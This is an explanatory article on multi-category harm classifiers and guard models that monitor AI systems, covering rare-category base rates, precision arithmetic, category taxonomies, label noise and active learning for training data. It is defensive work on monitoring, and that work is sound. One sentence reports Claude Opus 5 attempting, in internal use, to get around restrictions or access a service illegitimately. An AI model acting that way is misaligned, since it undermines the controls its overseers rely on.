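# Multi-category harm classifiers for monitoring AI systems, and the problem of rare categories

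## What a multi-category harm monitor does and why rare categories are hard

A multi-category harm monitor is software that gives each text entering or leaving an AI system a separate score for each of several kinds of harm, such as self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors. Companies that run chatbots use these monitors to enforce their rules and to find out how often their own models produce harmful text. The technique grew out of social media moderation, where platforms trained classifiers on posts that people had labelled. Much of the newer work relies on guard models, which are separate models that classify an AI system's prompts or responses as harmful or not.

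A harm category is a kind of harm that the monitor scores separately. Some categories are fairly common, but others, including several of the most serious, appear in fewer than one text in a thousand. Much of the difficulty of building a good monitor comes from these rare categories.

### Where the monitor sits and what a flag leads to

The monitor can take as input the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a family of small guard models, supports all three options. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, judges a response in the context of its prompt, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. The same response can be harmless or alarming depending on the prompt. For example, "about two spoonfuls" could answer a question about sugar or one about poison.

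A check on the prompt can stop the model before it writes anything, but the model refuses many worrying prompts anyway, and some innocent-looking ones lead to harmful output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its GPT-5.6 models, gives the monitor's results on a deliberately hard set of biology cases. The monitor caught 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated text and 94.8% overall, so checking both probably catches cases that checking only one would miss.

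Some harm only becomes visible across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It also describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. A monitor that scores one message at a time will miss some of these cases however well its developers train it.

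The mildest response to a flag is a log entry that someone may study later. In the GPT-5.6 system, certain flags pause an answer while it is streaming, and a separate check then blocks the rest or lets it resume. OpenAI also runs a cascade, in which a fast classifier screens conversations for biology and cybersecurity topics. The classifier passes the conversations it flags to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block.

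Trained staff later review the flagged account or conversation, considering its context and past behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation.

### Why operators keep the categories apart

A harm monitor should report the type of harm, because different types call for different responses. When a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. When a user seems at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, and if a teenager with a linked parental account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents. If a monitor reported only "unsafe", someone would still have to work out which response the case needs.

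The categories also require different expertise. Judging whether a question about viruses is dangerous takes a biologist, while self-harm conversations call for clinical judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that users' intentions in these conversations are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear.

Legal obligations also differ by category. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but no comparable duty covers rude or hateful messages. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers specifically for child sexual abuse material and reports what it finds. It also uses hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images.

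Tolerance for error also differs by category. Banning an innocent user does much more damage than showing a helpline number to someone who didn't need it. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from an attacker or from someone defending a network. When OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 safeguards stricter, it accepted more friction for harmless users in this category and let them retry on a less capable model. An operator can make such choices for each category only if the monitor's output keeps the categories separate.

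Classifiers can also separate degrees of severity within a category. A call to kill the members of a group has different consequences from the claim that they are dishonest, though both are hateful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early OpenAI moderation classifier with eight outputs. Five cover broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The drawback of this finer division is that each severe subcategory is rarer than the category that contains it.

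### Binary, multi-class and multi-label classification

Take a harmless message to a shop: "The parcel came two days late and the mug inside was cracked."

A customer's message might report both a late delivery and damaged goods. A binary classifier makes one yes/no prediction about the message, such as whether it is a complaint. A multi-class classifier picks exactly one label from a list, so it would record only one of the two problems. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes/no prediction for every label, so it can assign both labels to this message and none to a thank-you note.

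Harm monitoring needs a multi-label classifier because harms overlap. A message can both threaten someone else and express an intention to self-harm, and a system that must choose one label will miss the other. Multi-class scores usually add up to one, so a high score for one category lowers the others. Multi-label scores don't have to add up to one, so several can be high at once, and all of them should be close to zero for most traffic.

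### Scores, thresholds and kinds of error

For each category, the classifier produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the apparent likelihood of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every text whose score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. *Llama Guard*, however, documents a wrapper that returns a verdict and category codes but no score, so users of the wrapper cannot set a threshold.

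Four quantities describe the result for one category:

- The base rate is the share of real traffic that belongs to the category.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the monitor flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, while precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful. When harmless texts outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one, a monitor can have a tiny false positive rate and still have very low precision.

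Accuracy, the share of texts that the monitor classifies correctly, is nearly useless for rare categories. With a base rate of 0.017%, a monitor that never flags anything classifies 99.983% of texts correctly.

### How rare the rare categories are

Markov and colleagues report rates that OpenAI published in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In a sample of the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content involving threats. These rates are now out of date because the users and the product have changed.

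Newer figures don't all count the same thing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Psychosis or mania shows up in about 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of the users active in a given week, so a monitor that scores whole accounts faces a less extreme imbalance than one that scores single messages.

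*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models gave answers that its policies disallow. For self-harm, GPT-5.4's rate was 3.7 per 100,000 responses. That is less than a tenth of the rate at which users raise the subject, roughly as expected if the model handles most such conversations acceptably. A monitor on responses may therefore have to find even rarer cases than a monitor on prompts.

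These rates also change between models. Disallowed extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, compared with a measured 63.4 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI revised its simulation method considerably in between, which may explain some of the drop.

Other numbers in recent system cards are not base rates, though they resemble them. The tests in the GPT-6 Astra card use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Anthropic gives a rate of under 0.01% of monitored completions for Claude Opus 5 in internal use, but this measures the model's own attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately, not how often users ask for something harmful.

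### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens one million texts for a category with a base rate of 0.017%. Of these texts, 170 are true cases and 999,830 are harmless. The monitor catches 153 of the true cases and also flags about 1,000 harmless texts. Only 153 of its roughly 1,153 flags are correct, so its precision is about 13% despite the low false positive rate.

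In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Precision reaches 50% when false positives equal true positives. At 90% recall, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.015%, or 153 false alarms in the million. For 90% precision, there could be only 17.

Here is what the same monitor, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would achieve at the published rates:

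| Source | Texts | Category | True cases per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | User prompts | Self-harm | 400 | 26% |
| Markov and colleagues | User prompts | Hateful content with threats | 170 | 13% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT messages | Suicidal ideation or intent | 500 | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT messages | Psychosis or mania | 100 | 8% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 responses | Disallowed sexual content | 1,102 | 50% |
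| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 responses | Sexual content involving minors | 123 | 10% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 responses | Self-harm | 37 | 3% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Only the base rate changes, and this reduces the share of flags that are correct from about one in two to one in thirty.

Published false positive rates are mostly far above 0.015%. *Llama Guard* reports rates of 2.8% and 12.6% for Llama Guard 3 on two test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench. These are harsh tests because both sets consist of safe prompts that look unsafe, which are less common in ordinary traffic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector named HERALD on more everyday material. HERALD raised no false alarms on programming and school mathematics problems, and its average rate over seven benchmarks was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the underlying model.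 On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions that resembles chat more than the other sets do, the rate was 2.9% to 6.1%. Even a rate of 1.2% would mean about 12,000 false alarms per million texts. These rates cover harm of any kind, and a single rare category would account for only part of them, but 1.2% is 80 times 0.015%.

Whether 13% precision is acceptable depends on what the flag triggers. If it sends the text to a second, more accurate model, a thousand unnecessary checks per million texts may be tolerable. Banning users on the basis of such a flag would be indefensible. False alarms also add up across categories, so ten categories with a 0.1% false positive rate each can together flag up to 1% of harmless traffic.

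The same arithmetic affects the base rates, which are often measured with a classifier. An operator who treated all 1,153 flags in the example as real cases would report a rate of 0.115%, nearly seven times the true one. OpenAI cautions that when events are this rare, small differences in method can significantly change the reported numbers. It seems wise to treat all the rates above as rough.

### What makes a rare category hard to handle

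The first difficulty is a shortage of examples to learn from. People would have to label about 5.9 million randomly chosen prompts to collect 1,000 cases of threatening hate. Developers can shorten the search with active learning, which uses the current model's scores to choose what people label next. But Markov and colleagues still had very little harmful material in some subcategories after several rounds of active learning.

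Rare categories also provide few examples for testing a monitor. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that an event needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. At the GPT-5.4 rate for disallowed self-harm answers, 700,000 responses would contain about 26 cases, so each case the monitor catches or misses would change its measured recall by almost four percentage points.

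Finally, developers' labelled data rarely resembles traffic. Public datasets tend to contain short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas the production prompts that Markov and colleagues worked with were usually much longer, and models trained on the public data did poorly on them. Developers also deliberately add harmful items to their samples, which would otherwise contain almost none. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the monitor from the worked example would produce 900 correct flags and one false alarm, a precision of 99.9%, compared with 13% in traffic.

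## Defining the categories and labelling examples

A classifier learns a category from labelled examples, so in practice the labels define the category. The labels depend on the written definition and on how consistently annotators, the people who assign the labels, apply it. A rate of labelling error that hardly matters for a common category can make the labels for a rare one unusable.

### Three category lists

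The written definitions in OpenAI's 2022 scheme are more detailed than its eight outputs. Sexual content has four levels: S3 for content involving minors, S2 for sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, S1 for other erotic content, and S0, the only acceptable level, for non-erotic material such as sex education. Hateful content also has acceptable levels, including one for hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Markov and colleagues argue that such subcategories reduce disagreement during labelling, presumably because labellers then have instructions for where to place borderline texts.

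Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories. Thirteen follow a hazard list from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and the last covers abuse of code interpreters. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a working group drew up an early version of the list in ten weeks. The group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 safety datasets, interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society, and refined its definitions by writing and reviewing prompts. The group expected to update the list often.

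A shared list of categories makes results comparable. *AILuminate* (2025) presents version 1.0 of a benchmark meant to provide a common language simple enough for industry, academia and regulators to adopt. This version has 12 hazards and does not include a thirteenth, for elections. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) also leaves elections out of its scheme, because that part of the standard is still unstable.

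Stepanov and Smechov's scheme for Opir is much more detailed, with 16 top-level labels, 126 mid-level labels and 854 bottom-level labels, 996 in total. Weapons of mass destruction alone has 67 bottom-level labels. Of the top-level labels, 14 name harms, one covers safe material (such as defensive cybersecurity and speech that argues against hate), and one covers uncertain cases.

The lists even differ on where to put sexual content involving minors. OpenAI treats it as a severe form of sexual content, Llama Guard 3 has a separate category for child sexual exploitation, and Opir has a top-level child safety label with 30 lowest-level labels under it.

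### How fine the list should be

The main problem with a coarse list of categories is that it can hide a rare harm inside a common one. Suppose 1,000 texts contain sexual content and 50 of them involve minors. A classifier with a single "sexual content" output catches 900 of the other 950 texts but only 10 of those 50. Its overall recall of 91% looks fine, but it misses 80% of the gravest cases, and nobody would notice this unless those cases had a separate label.

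Narrower categories have fewer examples each. In one of OpenAI's experiments, active learning raised the share of threatening hate in the labelled sample to 0.67%, or about 13 texts in a batch of 2,000. Splitting that category into five would leave fewer than three texts in each, on average. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe* merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories for this reason. The recipe can expand each category back into the hazards it contains, but it cannot recover which of them applied to a particular text.

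Developers who generate their training texts can avoid some of this, because they decide how many examples each label gets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from Astroware AI, describes a scheme with 2,940 subcategories and about 1.26 million training and test records, or roughly 430 per subcategory. The model has only 75 output labels, and the developers use the subcategories mainly to plan the data and locate failures. For arson, the scheme lists terms that criminals share with legitimate users, such as "accelerant", and fire investigation as a likely source of false alarms. The developers can then generate a harmful and a harmless text on nearly the same subject, which would be hard to do for a label as broad as "crime".

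*HaloGuard 1.0* also lists the risks of fine-grained schemes: categories with few examples, inconsistent boundaries and incorrect labels. Its developers generate extra examples for subcategories that have too few and use another model to check the labels. But generated examples may not resemble what users write, and 430 of them are less useful than 430 real ones.

It is less clear whether finer categories also improve the basic safe/unsafe decision. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 34,248 samples with 12 core categories. Annotators could also choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, and the team created nine further categories from these descriptions. This seems a good way to find gaps in a list of categories.

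The team then trained guard models that were given the list either with or without the nine additions. The longer list raised the average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.787 to 0.803 over four tests. After the team added examples of models refusing harmful requests to the training data, the shorter list scored higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.808. Any benefit from the longer list is therefore small and depends on the rest of the training data.

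A sensible compromise is to label examples with finer categories than the monitor reports, since a team can merge fine labels quickly but has to reread the texts to split a coarse one. The monitor should still have separate outputs for severe subcategories that need a different response, even when examples are scarce.

### Relations that the definitions create

Some categories contain others. By OpenAI's definitions, every text in S3 (sexual content involving minors) is also sexual content, so software can add the broader label whenever a text is labelled S3. If the labelling tool doesn't enforce this rule, some texts will be labelled S3 but not sexual content, and the classifier for sexual content will learn from them as harmless examples.

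Ghosh and colleagues made "Sexual Minor" a separate category from "Sexual" so that customers could moderate the two independently. An annotator may therefore tick only "Sexual Minor". Anyone who combines this dataset with one that follows OpenAI's scheme has to add the "Sexual" label to those examples.

Other pairs of categories overlap only partly. A threat to kill the members of an ethnic group fits both OpenAI's category for threatening hate and its category for violence, which includes threats. Clearer definitions cannot remove this overlap because such a threat is both hateful and violent.

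Both OpenAI and MLCommons tried to make their categories as mutually exclusive as possible. This helps when the boundary between two categories is vague. For example, hate and harassment are easier to separate if the definition of hate requires that the attack be motivated by the target's group identity. But it is a mistake to make annotators choose between two harms when both are present.

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to select the smallest set of categories that fits, but allowed three or four where the context requires them. In one sample, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught. Its labels are illegal weapons and criminal planning, but not violence. These labels are defensible, but a violence classifier trained on this sample will learn to treat the request as non-violent.

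Rules that allow only one main label make this worse. Suppose annotators file 60 of 100 threats against groups under hate and the other 40 under violence. If an unticked category counts as a "no", the violence classifier gets 40 of these texts as positive examples and 60 as negative ones. The labels also make it look as if hate and violence never co-occur, which would distort any later measurement of how often categories overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives each training example one primary label, although the model may output several categories when it runs.

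The simplest remedy is to ask about each category separately and record the main one in an extra field. In existing data with only one label per example, treating the unselected categories as unknown is safer than treating them as absent.

Definitions also limit what a developer can conclude from someone else's test set. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, an older service for moderating online comments, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. On violence in OpenAI's own test set, their classifier scored 0.74 and Perspective scored 0.52. On the "threat" label in a public set of comments from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, their classifier scored 0.61 and Perspective scored 0.75. The two categories match only approximately, and each system did better under the definitions it was built for.

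### Checking the labels

OpenAI's researchers began quality control by writing instructions with detailed definitions and many examples. They then held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous texts and cases where the outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, and revised the instructions afterwards. When instructions are vague, annotators rely on personal judgement, and the classifier learns from inconsistent labels.

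The next step is to measure how well annotators follow the instructions. For a rare category, agreement on the positive labels is a better measure than overall agreement, the share of all texts that two people label the same way. Overall agreement is misleading for the same reason as accuracy. Suppose two annotators check 10,000 texts for threatening hate. Both mark the same six texts, and each marks four more that the other does not. They agree on 9,992 texts, or 99.92%, but only six of the ten texts each person marked were also marked by the other, so their agreement on the positive labels is 60%.

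For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore drew 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the current model scored above 50%, rather than choosing texts to audit purely at random. The first group reveals harmless texts that annotators labelled harmful, and the second gives some idea of the harmful texts they missed. An auditor relabelled all 20, and the team calculated the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as correct.

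Here is how that might look for one category:

- Of the 10 texts labelled harmful, the auditor confirms seven and rejects three.
- Of the 10 texts with high scores, the auditor finds eight harmful. The annotators had marked six of these and missed two.
- Together that makes 13 correct positive labels, three false ones and two misses, so precision is 81%, recall is 87% and F1 is 84%.

Because the team calculates this separately for each category, it can see which definition is causing trouble and retrain annotators on it.

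The recall figure is probably too optimistic. A kind of threat that both the annotators and the model overlook will rarely get a high score, so the auditor won't see it. The samples are also tiny. If seven out of ten labels are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An audit of this size can show that a category is badly labelled, but it takes several rounds to get a reliable estimate.

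OpenAI also searched the existing training data for wrong labels:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Let each model score the half on which it did not train.
3. Flag every text where the model's prediction disagrees with the label.
4. Have people audit a random portion of the flagged texts.
5. If more than 30% of the audited texts have wrong labels, relabel all the flagged texts.

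The split matters because a model can memorise the errors in its own training data and then reproduce them. If the models flag 400 texts and an audit of 50 of them finds 18 wrong labels, the error rate in the sample is 36%. The team then relabels all 400 and can expect to correct about 144.

This method finds careless mistakes better than shared misunderstandings. If annotators consistently mark news reports about threats as threats, both models will learn the same rule and their predictions will match the mistaken labels. The method also works worse for rare categories. With 40 positive examples, each model trains on about 20, so many disagreements will come from a weak model, and the audit may stay below 30% even though some labels are wrong.

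### Label noise at low base rates

When a category is rare, even a low rate of annotator error can make most of the positive examples wrong, just as a low false alarm rate can make most of a monitor's alerts false. In the random sample from the active learning experiment, 0.03% of texts contained threatening hate. This is higher than the 0.017% that OpenAI reported for user prompts, and it may rest on only about two texts, since the experiment had three rounds of about 2,000. As an illustration, suppose that annotators label one million texts at this rate, find every true case and wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless texts. They would correctly mark 300 texts and wrongly mark about 1,000, so 77% of the positive examples would be wrong.

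| Share of true cases | Harmless texts wrongly marked | True positives per million | False positives per million | Share of positive labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (random sample) | 0.1% | 300 | 1,000 | 77% |
| 0.67% (enriched sample) | 0.1% | 6,700 | 993 | 13% |
| 0.67% (enriched sample) | 1% | 6,700 | 9,933 | 60% |

Enriched samples provide more examples, and their positive labels are also more likely to be correct. In the middle row, only 13% of positive labels are wrong, although the annotators are no more careful than before.

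I would not count on the full improvement. Enriched samples contain many harmless texts that look harmful, because active learning selects texts with high or uncertain scores. Annotators will probably make more mistakes on these than on obviously harmless texts, such as requests for recipes. If their error rate rises to 1%, as in the last row, 60% of the positive labels are wrong even in the enriched sample.

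To keep wrong labels below 5% of the positive set, annotators could mark only about one in 63,000 harmless texts as harmful in the random sample, or one in 2,800 in the enriched one. Few people can label that reliably for long. Checking the positive labels a second time takes much less work, since in the random sample it means rereading 1,300 texts rather than a million. If the second reader removes 90% of the false positives and keeps all the true ones, 100 wrong labels remain beside 300 correct ones, and the share of wrong labels falls from 77% to 25%.

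Taking the majority label from three people would be even more accurate if their mistakes were independent, but they usually aren't, because a sarcastic or ambiguous text is likely to mislead several people at once.

If annotators miss 20% of the 300 true cases, the classifier loses a fifth of its scarce positive examples. The 60 missed texts end up among almost a million harmless ones, where they barely affect the quality of the negative set.

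*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia et al., 2023) describes label noise with two rates for each category: how often a true "no" becomes a "yes", and how often a true "yes" becomes a "no". If these rates are known, training can correct for them. A standard condition in this work is that the two rates add up to less than one. When a category is rare, rates that easily meet this condition can still make most of the positive labels wrong. In the example above, the rates add up to only 0.001, but 77% of the positive labels are wrong.

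The method also assumes that mistakes depend only on the category and not on the individual text, which is doubtful for harmful content. Li and colleagues, who work with general multi-label data, point out that labelling errors can create false correlations, such as one between "fish" and "sky".

### Where the labels in public datasets come from

Few teams label everything themselves, so it matters who or what labelled the data they download. For Aegis 2.0, 12 annotators labelled whole conversations, and each conversation received at least three labels. A majority vote decided whether the conversation was safe, and its prompt received the same verdict.

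Labelling the responses took more work, because a user's prompt can make a conversation unsafe even when the model politely refuses. If people had judged a conversation unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues used a "jury" of three language models to label the response itself as harmful or not. Models trained on the jury's labels had F1 scores between about 0.74 and 0.89 on two tests of response classification, compared with only 0.51 and 0.52 when the team copied the conversation labels to the responses instead.

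The jury decides by majority whether a response is safe or unsafe, but it assigns every category that any of its three models names. If each model wrongly added a particular category to 1% of unsafe responses, independently of the others, the jury would wrongly add it to about 3%. For a rare category, these false labels could easily outnumber the true cases. The jury also isn't an entirely independent judge, because the team chose the models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, another guard model.

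Developers who use this dataset should also decide deliberately whether to treat ambiguous texts as safe or unsafe. Of the 29,048 samples with human labels, 3,840 have "Needs Caution" as their majority label. The team treated these as safe in its experiments. Treating them as unsafe would increase the number of unsafe samples by about a quarter, from 15,012 to 18,852.

Other datasets get their category labels entirely from models. For *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain, which has safe/unsafe labels but no harm categories. They used GPT-4.1 to add harm categories to the unsafe samples, and they call the task "weakly supervised", meaning that the model learns from labels that are easy to produce but of uncertain quality. Their main benchmarks test only whether a text is harmful, so GLiGuard's good results there do not show that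 it assigns the right category.

There is some indirect evidence that the categories carry useful information. When Zaratiana and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe whenever GLiGuard assigned it a harm category, average F1 on five prompt benchmarks rose from 87.0 to 87.7. But F1 fell by four points on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

Generated texts are often written to fit a label chosen in advance. For Opir, a language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each label in the scheme, and a panel of three models checked that the prompts were unsafe. An unsafe prompt can pass this check even if it belongs under a different label from the one it was written for, so the check is weak evidence that prompts are correctly assigned among the 854 narrow labels.

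### Disagreement between annotators

There is little public evidence on which harm categories cause the most disagreement among labellers. Ghosh and colleagues report overall agreement of about 74%, which could reflect moderate disagreement in every category, or near-perfect agreement on weapons and very little on harassment.

Disagreement between annotators is best documented for hate speech. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which agreement between the authors, amateurs and expert annotators was only 14%. When they disagreed, it was most often because the authors had identified hate speech where the annotators saw none. Feminist and anti-racist activists also differed systematically from ordinary crowd workers. The level of disagreement may not be the same for other categories, or for instructions with clearer definitions.

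Majority voting can lose true examples of a rare harm when less experienced annotators tend to miss them. Suppose an expert recognises 80% of the true cases in a category, while two less experienced annotators recognise 40% each. If their judgements are independent, a majority vote among the three finds only 54%. Keeping the individual labels avoids some of this loss, since the team can send every text with at least one positive label to an expert. It also preserves information about uncertainty. Markov and colleagues point to work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in which models trained on separate annotators' labels performed at least as well as models trained on combined ones, and their uncertainty tracked disagreement between annotators.

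## Finding and making training examples for rare categories

Even with clear definitions, careful annotators will find few harmful examples if almost everything they read is harmless. Developers therefore take examples from public datasets, use a model to search their own traffic, or have a language model write the examples they cannot find.

### The gap between public data and real traffic

Public data is the quickest place to start, but a classifier trained on it can fail badly on conversations with AI systems. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector built at IBM from 40,000 Reddit posts. The positive examples came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and the negative ones from a forum for teenagers. The detector had 98% precision and 96% recall on Reddit posts held back for testing, but 30%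 precision and 36% recall on 20,000 labelled items from IBM's internal logs of language model use.

The drops in precision and recall have different causes. Precision is low because self-harm cases are rare in the logs. The published percentages imply that there were 89, a base rate of about 0.45%, whereas about half of the Reddit posts were positive. Even if the detector had kept its Reddit recall and false positive rate, its precision on the logs would have been only about 20%. The drop in recall is a real failure of the detector, which found only 32 of the 89 cases.

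Zhang and Ren suggest that language models write differently from people, and that people use these models for many more purposes than two Reddit forums cover. To test the first idea, they had another model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, although most of the paraphrases were very close in meaning to the originals. Wording alone therefore seems to affect recall, but a paraphrased Reddit post is still not much like a chatbot's answer.

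OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem with their classifier, which picked up quirks of its training data. It gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets. It also sometimes flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful.

Zhang and Ren repaired their detector by running it on the logs, having people check the items it flagged, and adding the false alarms to the training data as a third class. The new detector found 83 of the 89 cases with only 18 false alarms, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 82%.

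That result probably overstates the detector's performance somewhat. The test set includes only items that all five annotators labelled the same way, so it leaves out the hardest cases. Zhang and Ren also don't say whether the logs they trained on overlap with the logs they tested on, and it is odd that adding harmless examples raised recall so much. Even if the reported result is accurate, the detector's precision would be about 34% if 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimates.

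### OpenAI's active-learning loop

Zhang and Ren's detector helped to choose its own new training data, which is a simple form of active learning. Markov and colleagues describe a fuller version that OpenAI used in 2022:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score every text with the current model.
2. Choose texts for labelling in three ways: some at random, some at random from those that score above a threshold in a category, and some whose scores are closest to 0.5.
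3. Pool these texts and resample them to make the selection more diverse.
4. Have people label the result, add it to the training data, train a new model and start again.

The random texts keep part of the training data representative of traffic. The high-scoring texts supply likely positives, along with harmless texts that the current model misclassifies. Labels for texts near 0.5 should teach the model the most, because its predictions there are the least certain. If a text scores 0.99 and an annotator confirms that it is harmful, the model learns very little from that label.

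In the resampling step, OpenAI grouped texts by some of their metadata and weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. If one group holds 10,000 candidate texts and another holds 100, simple random sampling would take 100 texts from the large group for every one from the small group. Square-root weights reduce that ratio to ten to one, so a single busy source is less likely to fill the batch. OpenAI also changed the mixture of the three selection methods over time, as traffic shifted and different categories needed attention.

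### What the loop gained

To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, once with active learning and once with random sampling. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled examples of public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, the team selected and labelled about 2,000 of them, and a new model trained on the enlarged dataset. The selected texts had the following labels:

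| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

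About 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. In every category, active learning improved the classifier more than random sampling did.

The paper's headline figure, a 22-fold gain for threatening hate, is the least certain number in the table. The random sample probably contained only about two cases, compared with about 40 in the active sample, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 170. For self-harm, the random sample contained about five texts and the active sample 111, which gives a range of roughly 9 to 70.

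The figure for sexual content is much more reliable, because it comes from comparing about 89 texts with more than 1,500. The true ratio is probably between 14 and 21. Active learning therefore seems to have made common harms more than ten times as frequent in the labelled data. It seems to have helped a lot with the rarest harms too, though the exact factor is unknown.

In any case, active learning saves a lot of labelling. At the rates in the table, collecting 1,000 examples of self-harm would take about 54,000 labels with active learning and 1.1 million with random sampling. For threatening hate, even active learning would need about 150,000 labels. Active learning also misses most of the available examples. A pool of 500,000 texts should contain about 450 cases of self-harm, but a batch of 2,000 selected from it includes only about 37 of them, partly because the batch has to cover eight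 categories.

Active learning can do worse than random sampling at the very beginning. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) simulated active learning on Wikipedia comments and on posts from ASKfm, a question-and-answer site. The share of positive texts in its 27 categories ranged from 13% down to 0.04%. Each run began with one positive and one negative example and added 100 labelled texts at a time, choosing either random texts, the top-scoring texts or the most uncertain ones.

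The measure was the total number of texts that people would have to read to find 80% of the positives, including those they labelled for training. Compared with random selection, the average cost changed as follows:

| Labelled texts | Wikipedia, top-scoring | Wikipedia, most uncertain | ASKfm, top-scoring | ASKfm, most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | +15% | −1% | +5% | +5% |
| 1,002 | +8% | −19% | −6% | −8% |
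| 2,002 | −2% | −39% | −15% | −16% |
| 8,002 | −45% | −55% | −28% | −28% |

Choosing the top-scoring texts worked poorly at first on Wikipedia because it kept returning positives similar to those the model already had. In rare categories the two methods performed about equally, since the classifier was unsure about even the highest-scoring texts. Yang and colleagues used a simple classifier based on word counts, so a modern pretrained model might get past the unproductive early stage with fewer labels. OpenAI's experiment began with 6,000 examples, so it may have skipped most of that stage.

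A dataset built this way no longer resembles traffic, so developers have to correct the scores of a model trained on it. They should also be wary of relying on how often categories appear together in the dataset.

### Harms that the model overlooks

Active learning depends on the current model's scores, so it rarely finds a kind of harm that the model scores low. Suppose a pool of 500,000 texts contains 150 threats against religious groups. Of these, 120 are explicit and 30 are veiled, such as "It would be a shame if something happened at your temple on Friday." If the model has only seen explicit threats, it may give the veiled ones a score of 0.02. That score is too low for the high-scoring part of the batch and too far from 0.5 for the texts to be selected as uncertain.

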